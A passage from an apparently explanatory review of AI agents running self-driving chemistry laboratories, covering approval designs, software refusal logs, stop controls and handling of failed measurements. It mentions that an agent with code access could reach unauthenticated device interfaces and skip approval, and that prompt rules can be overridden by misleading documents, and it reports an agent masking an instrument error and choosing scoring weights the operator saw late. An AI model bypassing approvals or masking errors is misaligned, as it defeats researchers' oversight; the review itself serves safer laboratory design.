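Both mechanisms depend on a good model of the reaction. *Safe-SDL* recommends cautious assumptions for new reactions until somebody has measured how much heat they release. This restricts a campaign meant to try untested recipes. Working at a small scale helps even if the model is poor, because it limits the energy a mistake can release.

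*Steering towards safe self-driving laboratories* (Leong, Griesbach and colleagues, 2024) also compares self-driving laboratories with self-driving cars, and argues that the laboratories need safeguards against everything from near misses to catastrophic failures as they take on more kinds of chemistry. Liu and colleagues suggest that a chemical-safety agent could assess the hazards before anyone approves a campaign's limits. They propose El Agente Seguro, which some of them helped to develop and which appeared in June 2026, but they haven't yet connected it to their own system.

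A language model could help here by recognising hazards that nobody put in a table. However, *Safe-SDL* cites benchmark tests in which language models often failed to identify laboratory hazards. Newer models may do better, but a reviewer would still have to treat "no hazard found" as unverified. A sensible division of work is for the model to suggest hazards and for a chemist to decide which are real and turn those into constraints.

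Existing rules on workplace safety, environmental protection and controlled substances apply to automated laboratories too. *Safe-SDL* suggests converting these rules into constraints where possible, for example a fire code's limit on the chemicals stored in a room. Software that checks one recipe at a time would miss a breach of that limit, because the limit applies to the total amount in the room. The paper also relates its design to the voluntary AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards institute.

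Official guidance specific to self-driving laboratories seems to be scarce and non-binding. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *Shaping the Future of Self-Driving Autonomous Laboratories Workshop*, for instance, recommends developing technology that connects instruments and computers across different organisations' access controls and firewalls. This recommendation is about linking equipment and doesn't help a reviewer decide whether to approve a search space.

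### Three permission designs

EOS requires the user to approve every state-changing operation. The colour-mixing campaign needs at least three approvals, for loading the laboratory, registering the protocol and submitting the campaign. This is little work for 30 experiments, but the third approval matters more than the first. Loading a laboratory description is routine, while submitting the campaign allows experiments across a ten-dimensional search space, which is defined in a different file from the submission. A scientist who approves the third request as quickly as the first two may never have looked at the search space.

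Requiring approvals becomes more of a burden when an agent chooses each experiment itself. A campaign of 20 measurements would need about 40 approvals if every submission and every recorded result required one, and some requests would come in the middle of the night. Either the equipment would wait until somebody woke up, or people would start approving requests without reading them. *Safe-SDL* warns about the second outcome, in which too much routine information wears down the operator's attention and oversight becomes a formality.

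Liu and colleagues' system for liquid chromatography–mass spectrometry (LC–MS) requires one approval per campaign. The agent drafts a card that lists the objective, the instrument method, the injection volume, the maximum number of injections and the wells it may measure. Software checks the method against the instrument's requirements before the card appears, so the researcher doesn't waste time on a method the instrument can't run. The researcher then approves or rejects the card. A separate switch lets the agent act, and an emergency stop overrides both the approval and the switch.

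After approval, the agent can submit wells, record results and repeat failed measurements without asking. Software compares each request with the approved limits. The agent can't approve its own campaign, measure an unlisted well, exceed the approved number of injections, delete records or alter the history of its tool calls.

This design focuses nearly all of the reviewer's attention on one decision, which people are more likely to make carefully than the last of 40. However, it worked with a short list of candidates. All 28 wells held finished reactions, and chemists had reviewed the plan before anyone prepared them. A continuous search space has no such list, and a card that showed only the limits of the space would not reveal a problem like the one with the oxidiser. Liu and colleagues describe their checks as operational rather than chemical. The checks control which requests reach the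 instrument but don't assess whether an experiment is hazardous.

In *La Agente Óptima*, the flow-chemistry platform is protected by RoBridge, a program on the robot's own computer. The agent must authenticate itself to use RoBridge, which accepts only one active campaign so that two agents can't compete for the reactor. RoBridge also rejects requests that conflict with the robot's current state or capabilities. Before any chemistry can start, a technician must log in on site and certify that the vials are where the software lists them.

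Certification requires someone to go to the bench and check that each vial is in its recorded position, because the files can't confirm this. If two catalyst vials had been swapped, every request would be valid and every run would finish normally, but the optimiser would attribute each catalyst's yields to the other. Certification doesn't cover the contents of the vials, so it would miss a solution that has gone off. Somebody could also move a vial later in a five-day campaign.

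The technician also doesn't review the search space. Before contacting any hardware, the agent showed the operator an example of the request it would send to the robot. That is a good way to catch a wrong unit or a mistaken reagent code, but one example can't show what the optimiser might propose later.

In the droplet campaign of *La Agente Óptima*, the operator instead approved experiments in small batches. This falls between approving every operation and approving the campaign once, and it lets the reviewer see some results before allowing more experiments. Batch approval suits quick experiments with a person nearby. The droplet campaign took 2 hours and 38 minutes, whereas the flow-chemistry runs continued overnight.

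A laboratory could combine a careful review of the search space, one approval for the campaign, a physical check of the bench and a pause after the first few runs. Deciding when to relax the supervision is harder. *Safe-SDL* suggests giving a system more freedom after it has completed hundreds of operations without an incident, and withdrawing that freedom automatically when an incident occurs. Hundreds is a reasonable number because, if incidents are independent, 300 operations without one rule out an incident rate above about 1% with 95% confidence, while 20 rule out only rates above about 14%.

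### The live chromatography campaign

Liu and colleagues ran their system on a real LC–MS instrument to measure the plate of oxidants, and their simulated searches later reused the measurements. The agent proposed the experiment based on the target reaction and the oxidants in the laboratory, and chemists reviewed the proposal. People then prepared the plate by hand, with 0.2 millilitres in each of the 28 wells, and left the reactions for 16 hours. The agent controlled only the measurements and their analysis.

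The laboratory had already made 11 single-well injections and one blank run before the main campaign. Soon after approving the campaign, the researcher asked the agent to measure every well and raised the limit from 20 injections to 30. The agent could therefore choose the order and the repeats, but could not leave out any wells. The campaign added 20 injections, 16 for the wells that nobody had measured yet and four for repeats.

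A background program watched for finished measurements. When one arrived, the program copied the file into the project's workspace, updated the campaign record and started a new turn for the agent. The agent analysed the file, recorded the result and chose what to do next. At every turn, the agent read the saved state instead of relying on the earlier conversation, so the loop could continue after a restart.

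The longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which the agent submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. In all, 26 of the 28 wells gave usable data. The agent flagged the other two as probable sample-transfer failures, and organic chemists confirmed its assignments.

The best well, which contained potassium permanganate, reached about 30% of the theoretical yield of the dye compound, and no other oxidant produced more than about 8% of that well's signal. Three of the others were too close together to rank, given a measurement uncertainty of about 13%. Each condition had only one well, so the campaign can't show how much the yields would vary between repeats. A separate analysis in the instrument maker's software also ranked permanganate first.

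The agent made 465 tool calls in the campaign's main workspace, and the software refused or deferred 12 of them.

| Reason | Requests | Where the software stopped them | What the refusal prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent execution was switched off | 1 | Laboratory server | An injection before the researcher had enabled the agent |
| The campaign already existed | 2 | Laboratory server | A second set of limits for the same experiment |
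| The agent repeated an identical call | 3 | Laboratory server | A runaway loop of resubmissions |
| The well was already in the queue | 3 | Laboratory server | Spending two injections on one well |
| Another session was using the instrument | 2 | Instrument computer | Two submissions competing for the instrument |
| The queue was full | 1 | Instrument computer | More than 20 runs in the queue |

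Requests that could affect the instrument were refused fairly often. Ten of the 12 refusals came when the agent tried to submit a well, in a campaign with 20 successful injections. The overall refusal rate was under 3% (12 of 465 tool calls), but most of those calls probably only read or analysed data.

Each refusal came with an explanation, and the agent generally responded sensibly. When the execution switch was off, it posted its request in the project's chat and left the researcher to turn the switch on. When another session was using the instrument, it resubmitted the wells one at a time. When the queue was full, it waited. A program that simply retried after every error could have kept the instrument's software busy all night.

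Only one of the refusals concerned permission, and most of the others dealt with duplicates and traffic. The agent never requested an unapproved method or tried to go over the injection limit. The campaign is therefore good evidence that the software can keep an agent from interfering with its own work or anyone else's, but much weaker evidence of what would happen if an agent persistently tried to exceed its authority.

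All 12 refusals also happened in the first 52 minutes, while the researcher was still setting things up, and none happened during the long unattended stretch. The agent may have learned from the earlier errors, or the instrument may just have been free and the campaign settled into a routine. One more refusal came after the team had exported the record. The agent resubmitted one of the two failed wells while somebody was operating the instrument directly, and the software on the instrument computer blocked it.

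### The stop controls

Nobody used the emergency stop or the ordinary stop button during the campaign. The ordinary button cancels what the agent is doing. The emergency stop blocks new submissions and prevents finished measurements from starting new turns until a person releases it. Neither interrupts an injection that is already running.

Letting an injection finish is reasonable for a chromatography run, which takes minutes and uses a tiny sample. Calling the same button an emergency stop on a heated reactor would be dangerous, because people expect an emergency stop to make the equipment safe. A laboratory that copies this design for synthesis would need a separate hardware stop that works even if the agent's software has crashed.

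*The ADePT framework for assessing autonomous laboratory robotics* calls for formal safety cases and documented limits when equipment operates unattended. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. The framework also cites research on robots that share a workspace with people, which supports testing the stop functions as well. By that standard, the chromatography system had documented limits but no test of its stop functions.

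A researcher could run such a test cheaply by loading a few blank samples, starting a campaign and pressing the emergency stop while the agent is choosing a well, during an injection, and again when several runs are waiting. The last case matters because the queue can hold 20 runs, and blocking new submissions doesn't by itself remove the old ones. Liu and colleagues also haven't tried a campaign in which a predefined problem pauses the work until a person decides whether to continue.

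### Ways around the checks in EOS

The approval step in EOS protects the laboratory only if requests go through it. According to UNC Robotics, the tool server that lets outside AI assistants use EOS had no authentication as of May 2026. Any program that could reach the server could find 50 tools, including ones that submit and cancel campaigns, change the optimiser's settings during a run and call device functions directly. The server's manual page mentions no approval step for outside assistants. Whether a person sees a request before it takes effect may therefore depend on the assistant's own program and settings.

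EOS also has an ordinary web interface for other software. UNC Robotics' *REST API* warned at the same date that this interface had no authentication either, and that unchecked access to expensive and possibly dangerous hardware could have severe consequences. A one-line command sent through the interface can make a pipette draw up 50 units of liquid from a given position. The manual states that such direct device control bypasses EOS's validation, resource allocation and scheduling.

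Each of those omissions could cause a different accident. Without validation, a device may receive a value outside the range in the task specification. Without resource allocation, the command may reach a pipette that a campaign is using. Without scheduling, it may arrive between two steps that must run one right after the other. EOS would not prevent the resulting damage, though the device's own limits might.

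People need direct control to test new equipment. UNC Robotics advises keeping both interfaces on a trusted network, with a login in front of the tool server and a firewall and VPN (an encrypted private connection) for any web access to the other interface. These measures keep strangers out but don't stop a program already running on that network. If a laboratory lets its agent run code there, the agent could in principle send a command straight to a device without the approval that its own tools require. The simplest remedy is to run that code where it can't reach either interface. A laboratory that installs a newer version of EOS should check whether UNC Robotics has added authentication since May.

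Tobias and Wahab consider the safety and security problems of self-driving laboratories manageable if people remain accountable and cybersecurity is strong. An interface without a login weakens both, because unauthorised people can use it and there may be no way to tell who sent a command. RoBridge and the chromatography system require authentication, and the chromatography system also records whose project each action belongs to.

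### Rules in software and rules in prompts

A laboratory can put a limit in the agent's prompt or in a program that handles the agent's requests. A prompt is easy to write and can express limits that are hard to program, such as "avoid measurements that won't change the conclusion". But the model may not follow it, because everything else in the context also affects the model's output. In the catalyst experiments, for example, GPT-5.1 kept searching narrowly despite instructions not to.

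The agent in Liu and colleagues' campaign had standing instructions to submit one well per turn and then wait for the result, but the software still had to refuse three requests for wells already in the queue. If the instructions had been the only safeguard, the laboratory would have measured those wells twice and used up part of the injection limit.

A model that follows a rule almost every time is still a weak safeguard when it makes many decisions. If it complies 99% of the time and its lapses are independent, a campaign with 20 submissions has an 18% chance of at least one breach. A program that compares each well with the approved list applies the same test every time, even if a misleading document or a malicious user has caused the model to disregard the rule. *Safe-SDL* likewise argues that lists of permitted materials still work when somebody has tricked the language model into ignoring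 its training.

Prompts are still useful alongside these programs. The chromatography agent had instructions to treat a refusal as information about what to correct, which probably helped it recover smoothly. These instructions made the agent easier to work with, but the laboratory didn't have to rely on them for protection.

The most important limits belong as close to the equipment as possible, where there are fewer ways to bypass them. Nine of the 12 refusals came from software on the laboratory server, which can check only the requests made through the agent's own tools. The other three came from software on the instrument computer, which also accounts for other sessions requesting the instrument.

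A software check can still enforce the wrong rule. If the approved search space contains a hazardous mixture, the program will allow it every time. Any change to the rule must also require approval, whoever makes it. In the chromatography campaign, the agent couldn't change its injection limit, but the researcher raised it directly in the campaign record without a new approval.

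## What can be changed while a campaign runs

A campaign can last for days, and people often discover problems with its setup only after it starts. A limit may be too wide, one objective may matter more than they thought, or fast stirring may turn the mixture to foam. Some corrections can take effect in the next experiment, others require the laboratory to close the campaign and open a new one, and a few have no proper procedure.

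### Item by item

The table compares EOS, La Agente Óptima and the chromatography system of Liu and colleagues. "Undocumented" means that the developers don't describe how to make a change or don't explain its effect, although the software may still allow it.

| Item | EOS | La Agente Óptima | Chromatography system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | Undocumented; the optimiser file sets it before the start | Only by opening a new campaign, which the agent does at the operator's request | No route in the interface after approval |
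| Search limits and constraints | Undocumented; also in the optimiser file | Only by opening a new campaign | No route in the interface; the approval card lists the permitted wells |
| Budget | Undocumented; the submission sets the total | Yes; the operator decides, and the agent runs the program again with a higher total | No route in the interface; the researcher edited the record directly |
| Optimiser settings | With Beacon, a user or connected assistant can change the language model's share of the choices; undocumented for the acquisition function | Only by opening a new campaign | No optimiser; a menu selects the language model, but the effect of switching mid-campaign is undocumented |
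| Advice to the language model | Yes, with Beacon; a user or assistant sends it through the web interface, the programming interface or the MCP server | Yes; the operator writes to the agent in the chat | Yes; the researcher writes in the project's chat, within the approved limits |
| Protocol | A user or assistant can reload it; the effect on a running campaign is undocumented | The agent can have the campaign program edited between runs; the flow platform keeps one type of experiment and one analytical method per campaign | No route in the interface for the instrument method or injection volume |
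| Equipment definitions | A user or assistant can reload them; the effect on a running campaign is undocumented | On the flow platform, a technician at the bench can correct the vial layout if the platform pauses for help | Undocumented |
| Past data | Assistants have read-only access to the database; undocumented for corrections | The agent or the program can add results at any time; no listed tool edits or deletes them | The agent can add results and notes and repeat failed wells, but can't delete records |
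| Stop and resume | A user or assistant can cancel a campaign, a run or a single task; EOS can also resume a campaign | The agent can pause, resume, end or reopen a campaign | The researcher can switch the agent off, cancel its current turn or press the emergency stop, and release it later |

The EOS documentation doesn't explain what happens when a user reloads a protocol that a running campaign is using, which is probably the most serious gap. UNC Robotics gives reloading as an example of what a user might ask an assistant to do after editing a protocol file. EOS might refuse the request, finish the campaign with the old version, or switch to the new version at the next experiment. Switching would do the most harm. If somebody added a second rinse after experiment 15 of 30, the optimiser would treat results from two different procedures as one set of data.

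A laboratory could test whether reloading a protocol affects a running campaign by starting a campaign in the virtual colour laboratory, changing a fixed value in the protocol, reloading it and checking which value the next experiments use. Until somebody has done this, it is safer to cancel the campaign before reloading anything it depends on.

According to the EOS manual, a function in the optimiser file creates the campaign's optimiser. If someone edits the limits in this file during a campaign, the optimiser that is already running will presumably keep the old limits, although the file will show the new ones.

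BO-MCP, the optimiser service in La Agente Óptima, is stricter. Its 22 tools include ones that pause, resume, end and reopen a campaign, but none that Müller and colleagues list can edit a specification. This is inconvenient when only one limit is wrong, but it means that all the experiments the optimiser chose under one campaign identifier share the same objective and search space.

The flow platform allows one physical correction during a run. If it pauses because of a problem with the samples, a window showing the current vial layout opens on the robot's own computer. A technician corrects the layout and signs for it, and the run continues. The platform rejects any other request for a new layout during a campaign.

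### Live settings and expert insights in EOS

Beacon, the EOS optimiser that alternates between a language model and a Bayesian method, lets users change three settings without restarting the campaign: the share of choices made by the language model, the number of past runs in its prompt, and a block of added context.

The first setting controls the share of choices made by the language model rather than the Bayesian optimiser, from none to all. Since language models have mostly been more useful early in a campaign, a scientist could set their share to 80% for the first ten steps and 20% for the next 20. The language model would then make about 12 of the 30 choices, about eight of them in the first ten steps. At the default of 50%, it would make about 15, about five of them in the first ten steps.

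Changing the share makes it harder to tell which method works better. Suppose the two are equally good, and that in the first ten steps any choice has a 40% chance of beating the best result so far, falling to 10% after that. With the shares above, about 30% of the language model's choices would be improvements, compared with 13% of the optimiser's, only because the language model made more of the early choices. To compare them fairly, the laboratory has to analyse each period separately, so it needs to record when the share changed.

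The history setting affects only the language model. At the default of 50 runs, the model receives every result of a 30-experiment campaign but only the last 50 results of a 150-experiment campaign. A scientist who distrusts some early results could shorten the history to hide them from the model, but the Bayesian method would still use them.

The added context is free text about the problem, such as an explanation of how the loss is calculated. Users can also send "expert insights" while the campaign is running. In an example from UNC Robotics, the user writes that high mixing speeds cause foaming and says to avoid values above 180. EOS includes the insight in the language model's next prompt and keeps it when the campaign resumes after an interruption.

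An insight is advice and doesn't alter the search space. The colour-mixing file allows speeds up to 200, so the Bayesian method could still propose 195. Beacon would also accept 195 from the language model, because it checks suggestions only against the permitted range. Advice may be enough if foam only spoils a measurement, but if foam could overflow onto the equipment, the upper limit has to be lowered. In EOS, that probably means cancelling the campaign and submitting a corrected one.

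Because insights persist, a mistaken one stays in use. UNC Robotics doesn't explain how to delete an insight, and a later correction might leave the model with two contradictory instructions. Language models recovered from misleading prompts in only some of the tests by Cissé and colleagues. It is therefore better to send an observation, such as "two of the three runs above 180 foamed", than a rule, such as "avoid values above 180", because the observation gives the model evidence to weigh.

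An assistant connected through the MCP server can also send an expert insight, so one language model's guess could enter another's prompt as expert knowledge. The record should show who or what wrote each insight.

### Closing a campaign and opening a corrected one

If the objective or search space has to change, the laboratory can start a new campaign and give it the old results:

1. Pause the campaign and let the current experiment finish.
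2. Export its settings and results.
3. Write the corrected specification.
4. Select the old results that are still valid.
5. Load them into the new campaign and continue.

According to BayBE's guide, a campaign gets its objective and search space when it is created, but accepts measurements from any source at any time. A new campaign with a different search space can therefore reuse earlier measurements. In the contact-angle campaign, the agent lowered the upper limit on ethanol from 60% to 50% in this way, without repeating any experiments.

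Several things can go wrong in the transfer. By default, BayBE accepts a result only if the value of each stepped setting is close to one of the listed steps. If an earlier campaign recorded a result at a light level of 60%, BayBE would reject it in a new search space with steps at 50% and 75% unless somebody switched off the check. The same results can also be added twice. If the second campaign already contains the first one's data and somebody merges both into a third, the surrogate model will count each copy as a separate measurement and underestimate the uncertainty for those recipes.

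The new campaign also has no record of earlier suggestions, including those that produced no result. In a search space made up only of listed options, BayBE normally avoids suggesting the same recipe twice, but a new campaign may propose one that has already failed. The laboratory has to keep a list of failures and exclude any recipe it knows to be impossible.

A new search space can be larger or smaller than the old one. In a campaign that ran entirely in software, Müller and colleagues' agent searched for organic laser molecules, each built from three kinds of fragment. The fragments could form 462,672 combinations, and the agent started with 360 made from small fragments. After 16 successful calculations, it expanded the search space to 2,592 candidates by taking the fragments in the best molecules and adding others with similar properties. The larger space contained all the original candidates,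 so every earlier result carried over.

This expansion meant the agent didn't have to search hundreds of thousands of candidates at once. The final search space held 2,592 candidates, about 0.6% of the total. But because the expansion built on the candidates that did well early, it would probably have left out a good molecule made from very different fragments.

### The RoboChem-Flex campaign

The physical flow-chemistry campaign of Müller and colleagues changed considerably over five days. It ran on RoboChem-Flex, a modular robot that pumps small portions of a reaction mixture through an illuminated tube. The test reaction, which the robot's developers had already published, uses light to attach a trifluoromethyl group (a carbon atom with three fluorines) to a starting compound.

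The agent could vary seven settings: the photocatalyst, the oxidant, the amount of each, the amount of trifluoroacetic anhydride (TFAA, which supplies the trifluoromethyl group), the light intensity, and the time in the reactor. The operator allowed 20 experiments and asked for yield as the main objective and a "green metric" of the agent's choice as the second. The agent planned to select six seed experiments itself and let the optimiser choose the other 14.

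#### A false start

The first run failed during analysis. The robot measures the product by nuclear magnetic resonance (NMR), which here detects fluorine atoms. The agent's request hadn't specified a type of NMR measurement, so the robot used its default, which didn't allow the requested acquisition time of 1.64 seconds. A program had already queued a duplicate run, so the agent stopped the robot's campaign.

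The agent then changed the acquisition time to 1.6 seconds, which the instrument would accept. This removed the error message but not its cause. The operator noticed that the default measured hydrogen instead of fluorine and added the correct type to the file of constants. The agent adopted it but kept 1.6 seconds, so the operator had to tell it to go back to 1.64. If nobody had stepped in, later runs might have finished without errors while measuring the wrong atoms. Because there were no valid results to transfer, the agent started again from nothing.

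#### The green score

The agent calculated the green score from the settings alone:

green score = 100 − 25 × (catalyst + TFAA + oxidant + light dose)

Each term in the brackets runs from 0 to 1. For the three chemicals, 0 is the smallest permitted amount and 1 the largest. The light dose is the light intensity multiplied by the time in the reactor, with intensity given as a fraction of its maximum and time on a similar scale. The agent explained that the score was not a formal measure of waste or environmental impact over a product's life.

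The optimiser then combined the two objectives:

combined score = (yield ÷ 100)^0.8 × (green score ÷ 100)^0.2

The operator's plan described the objective as weighted towards yield. The operator asked how the scoring worked, and got the full formula, only after 16 valid results. By then the formula had guided 11 of the optimiser's choices. The weights were reasonable for a campaign that put yield first, but the operator should have seen them before the campaign started.

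#### From two objectives to one

The best seed gave a yield of 30.0%. After nine valid results, the team moved the campaign to a replacement workstation, where the agent began a new campaign with those results as its starting data. The yield reached 36.6% in experiment 16 and 48.5% in experiment 17, which was the best of the 14 two-objective experiments.

After experiment 20, the operator asked for a new campaign that would use all the valid data but optimise yield alone. The agent prepared it, checked it without contacting the robot, and waited for permission. It recommended five more experiments. When the operator asked how many would fit in before the next morning, it suggested eight, and the operator agreed. The first of them, experiment 21, gave a yield of 58.8%. Only two more experiments produced valid results before the campaign ended, and neither gave a higher yield.

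BO-MCP stores the series of 23 experiments as five records, although it looks like one campaign: the false start, the first nine results, the continuation to 20, the yield-only campaign, and a later copy of the yield-only campaign that the team restarted from the existing data. Anyone who opened only the last record could miss that most of the experiments had been chosen for a different objective.

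#### Whether the new objective made the difference

The winning recipe used 24% more TFAA and 51% more catalyst than the previous best. The agent explained that the optimiser could increase both because the green score no longer constrained it. This explanation is plausible, but the numbers only weakly support it.

| | Experiment 17 | Experiment 21 |
|---|---|---|
| Yield | 48.5% | 58.8% |
| Green score | 82.5 | 74.4 |
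| Combined score | 0.54 | 0.62 |

Experiment 21 was also better on the old combined score. The drop in its green score lowered that score by only about 2%, which a rise in yield from 48.5% to 49.8% would have offset. The optimiser might therefore have found this recipe under the old objective too, if the surrogate model predicted a large gain in yield. This could be tested without using any chemicals, by loading the same 20 results into the two-objective optimiser several times and seeing what it suggests for experiment 21.

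#### The comparison with a human-directed campaign

Müller and colleagues compared the agent's campaign with a human-directed one for the same reaction on the same robot. Both campaigns used Bayesian optimisation, so the comparison is between two ways of running an optimiser.

| | Agent | Human-directed |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | 23 | 50 |
| Best yield | 58.8% | 70.9% |
| Best yield for the same spending on consumables | 58.8% | 63.9% |
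| Experiments with zero yield | 2 | 27 |

The agent's campaign used 39% as much starting material and cost 13% less overall, including $109.55 in language-model fees, which were higher than the cost of the chemistry. Its best recipe also used less reagent per unit of product.

The 13% saving comes mainly from stopping after 23 experiments. If the human-directed campaign had stopped once it had spent as much on consumables as the agent's did, it would have reached 63.9% with no language-model bill. Excluding the cost of people's time, it would then probably have cost less than the agent's campaign and produced a better result.

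The evidence for using the agent is stronger on waste, since only 9% of its experiments gave no product, against 54% in the human-directed campaign. The agent could also save specialist work, because it wrote the campaign program and transferred the data itself. But the agent's campaign still needed attention, and the operator sent 69 messages. The robot worked for 34 of the campaign's 128 hours and was idle for the rest, mostly at night and during a 45-hour stop to prepare hardware.

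There was only one campaign of each kind, and luck in the first few experiments can affect all the later ones. The agent also pursued a combined objective in 14 of its 23 experiments. A second pair of campaigns, both optimising yield from the start under the same spending limit, would be a much better test.

### The injection limit

In Liu and colleagues' chromatography campaign, the researcher raised the injection limit from 20 to 30 about 20 minutes after approving the campaign, so that the agent could measure every well. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign record. The software then enforced it as if someone had approved it on a card.

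The edit did no harm, because the person who wanted the change was also entitled to approve it, and the campaign used only 20 injections. But someone without that authority could have changed the limit in the same way if they had access to the record, and no second card would have appeared. Liu and colleagues list the missing amendment route among the system's limitations.

The software could handle an amendment simply, by showing a second card with the old limit, the new one and the number of injections already used. The old limit would stay in force until somebody approved the change. The software would save both versions so that a reader could tell which limit applied to each injection. The laboratory could instead close the campaign and approve another, but the injection count might restart from zero, and the laboratory would then have to add the two counts itself.

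### What a change does to the evidence

Earlier measurements stay valid when the objective, the search limits, the budget or the optimiser changes. For example, if the laboratory decides to ignore the green score, a yield of 48.5% measured at 16 minutes is still correct, and the laboratory only has to recalculate the score of every old experiment with the new formula. It can also keep results outside a new limit, provided the recorded settings are the ones the equipment really used.

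After a change to the protocol, the reagents or the instrument, the same recipe may give a different result. The chromatography agent had instructions to use one instrument method throughout, because peak areas from different methods aren't comparable. After the campaign, the researchers recalculated the product amounts from the stored ultraviolet readings instead of the mass signal. They did this for every well, so the results remained comparable.

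If the equipment has changed, the laboratory can repeat a few old recipes to check whether the old data still hold. A single repeat is a weak check, because with a measurement uncertainty of 13%, as in the chromatography campaign, two readings of the same recipe can differ by up to about 36% by chance (at 95% confidence). Repeating four different recipes once each and averaging the differences would reveal a common shift of about 18%. If there is a shift, leaving out the old results or openly correcting them is safer than combining them unchanged with the new ones.

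Changing the goal after seeing the results can mislead readers even when every measurement is sound. Suppose a laboratory tracks five unrelated measures, and each has a 5% chance of appearing to improve by luck. The chance that at least one does is 23%. If the laboratory then makes that measure its goal, readers may think it achieved by design what happened by luck. They can allow for this only if they know the original goal and when it changed.

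Experiments run after a goal is revised can still test the new goal fairly. The RoboChem-Flex operator switched the goal to yield before experiment 21, so the 58.8% yield was not picked out afterwards to suit the new goal. Müller and colleagues also report the switch. If they had not, "from 30% to 59% in 23 experiments" would suggest that the optimiser had targeted yield alone throughout, and a laboratory that tried to repeat the campaign would set up a different one.

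The same applies to smaller rules, such as when a measurement may be repeated. During the RoboChem-Flex campaign, the operator began to allow repeats of measurements that had failed the robot's quality check, and later allowed them after a different kind of error too. Both changes were reasonable, but they affected which experiments produced a valid result. Experiment 17, the best of the two-objective phase, was a repeat of a run that had failed the check. A reader therefore needs to know which rule applied to each experiment, not just the final rule.

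## Failed measurements and when the agent should step in

An optimiser works with numbers, so when an experiment goes wrong, somebody has to decide which number, if any, to send it. A yield of 0% may mean that the reaction made no product or that the instrument failed to detect the product. In the contact-angle campaign of Möller and colleagues, the rule for handling failed measurements did more damage than the failures did.

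### Four events that can look alike

| Event | Example | What the optimiser should receive | What the record should contain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad result | A reaction makes no product | The measured value, even if it is 0% | A valid measurement |
| Impossible setting | The stock solutions can't produce the mixture | No value, but a corrected search space | The rejected settings and the reason |
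| Failed measurement | A camera can't find the edge of a droplet | Nothing until a repeat succeeds | The attempt, the error message and any raw data |
| Drifting instrument | A lamp slowly dims | Nothing from the suspect period until somebody has checked or corrected it | The suspect results, the reference readings and the time of recalibration |

Poorly designed software can record the first three as the same entry, such as a zero or a very bad score. If the goal is to minimise something and the program stores a failed reading as 0, the failure can look like the best result of the campaign. GEECS-Plugins avoids this when it moves the equipment to the best setting at the end of a run by considering only feasible points without errors.

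*Embodied AI for Scientific Discovery* proposes five labels for finished trials: valid positive, valid negative, inconclusive, execution failure and censored. A censored result gives only a limit, as when a saturated detector shows that the true value is at least as high as the reading. The laboratory should fix the rule for assigning these labels before the campaign, because people may otherwise be tempted to call a disappointing result a failed measurement.

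### The contact-angle campaign

RAISE is a robotic platform that mixes liquids and measures their contact angle, the angle at which the edge of a droplet meets a surface. A lower angle means the liquid spreads more. The operator asked the agent for a mixture of water, ethanol and the detergent SDS with a contact angle within 1° of 65°. The search space allowed up to 60% ethanol and up to 1% SDS.

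The agent used published data to choose two starting mixtures, which gave angles of 71.4° and 72.7°. Two suggestions from the optimiser lowered the best angle to 70.3°. The operator then approved ten more experiments. One of the suggestions contained 60% ethanol, and the platform rejected it as impossible. With two stock solutions, the platform could guarantee each one only up to half its original concentration, which limited ethanol to 50%. The operator hadn't mentioned this limit in the instructions.

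The campaign program recorded every failure as 180°, the theoretical angle for a liquid that doesn't wet the surface at all. The optimiser therefore received the worst possible score for a mixture that the robot had never made. Its next eight suggestions all contained less than 20% ethanol, and none of them beat 70.3°.

After the operator explained the limit, the agent lowered the maximum to 50% and moved the 13 real results into a new campaign, leaving out the false value of 180°. Within two experiments the optimiser found 68.6° at 32% ethanol. The only changes were the new limit and the removal of the false value, so this is good evidence that the false value had been hindering the search.

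But the new campaign still had the 180° rule. In the next five experiments, the platform failed to measure the angle for two mixtures with 30% to 36% ethanol, close to the best mixture so far. It returned the message "contact angle measurement failed, retry experiment", but the program entered 180° both times without retrying.

The experimentalist, not the agent, found the cause. The backlight had moved slightly relative to the droplet, which disrupted the software that traces the droplet's outline. Nobody told the agent about this during the campaign.

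The agent found the error in the data while reviewing the results. It recognised that a missing angle should not be treated as a bad one and proposed a third campaign. It combined the earlier records, removed 13 duplicates and the three false values, and restarted from the remaining 18 valid observations. The revised program would retry a failed mixture up to twice, then drop it without sending the optimiser a value. Five more experiments brought the best angle to 68.1°. None of them failed, so the campaign did not test the new rule.

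The operator then allowed one last experiment, which the agent chose without the optimiser. A mixture with 50% ethanol and 0.75% SDS gave 67.8°, the best result of the session but still outside the target window.

The agent had avoided higher SDS levels for that experiment because both failed measurements had occurred at those levels. But if the backlight caused the failures, they were not evidence against using more SDS. The agent had removed the false values from the optimiser's data, but the failures still influenced its own choice of SDS level.

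The fall from 71.4° to 67.8° is larger than the 2.2° spread between three readings of one mixture, but the last steps, from 68.6° to 67.8°, are well within that spread. The agent concluded that ethanol and SDS alone probably could not reach 65°. It recommended repeating the best mixture before accepting this, which was sensible because the conclusion relied on a single reading at the edge of the search space.

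### What one false value does to the surrogate model

A small Gaussian process shows how a false value affects predictions for nearby recipes. The numbers are invented, and the example is not a reconstruction of the RAISE model. The only setting is the percentage of ethanol, and the prior mean is an angle of 90°. The model uses the squared-exponential kernel from the earlier mixing-time example, with a length scale of 10 percentage points and a noise variance equal to 1% of the signal variance. The only valid measurement is 70° at 30% ethanol.

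At 33% ethanol, the correlation with that measurement is exp(−3² ÷ 200), or 0.956. The prediction is:

90 + (0.956 ÷ 1.01) × (70 − 90) ≈ 71°

Now suppose that a measurement fails at 36% and the program enters 180°. The two points are equally far from 33%, so they get the same weight. Their correlation with each other is 0.835, which makes the weight 0.956 ÷ (1.01 + 0.835), or 0.518. The new prediction is:

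90 + 0.518 × [(70 − 90) + (180 − 90)] ≈ 126°

One false value has raised the prediction by 55° for a mixture very close to a good one. It has also made the model overconfident. At 36% ethanol, the standard deviation of the prediction falls from 56% of its starting value to 10%. The optimiser is now unlikely to return, because the region seems both bad and well explored.

The size of the penalty matters a lot. If the program entered the worst real reading so far, say 75°, instead of 180°, the prediction at 33% would be about 72°. The 75° entry would still be a made-up measurement, but it would do far less harm.

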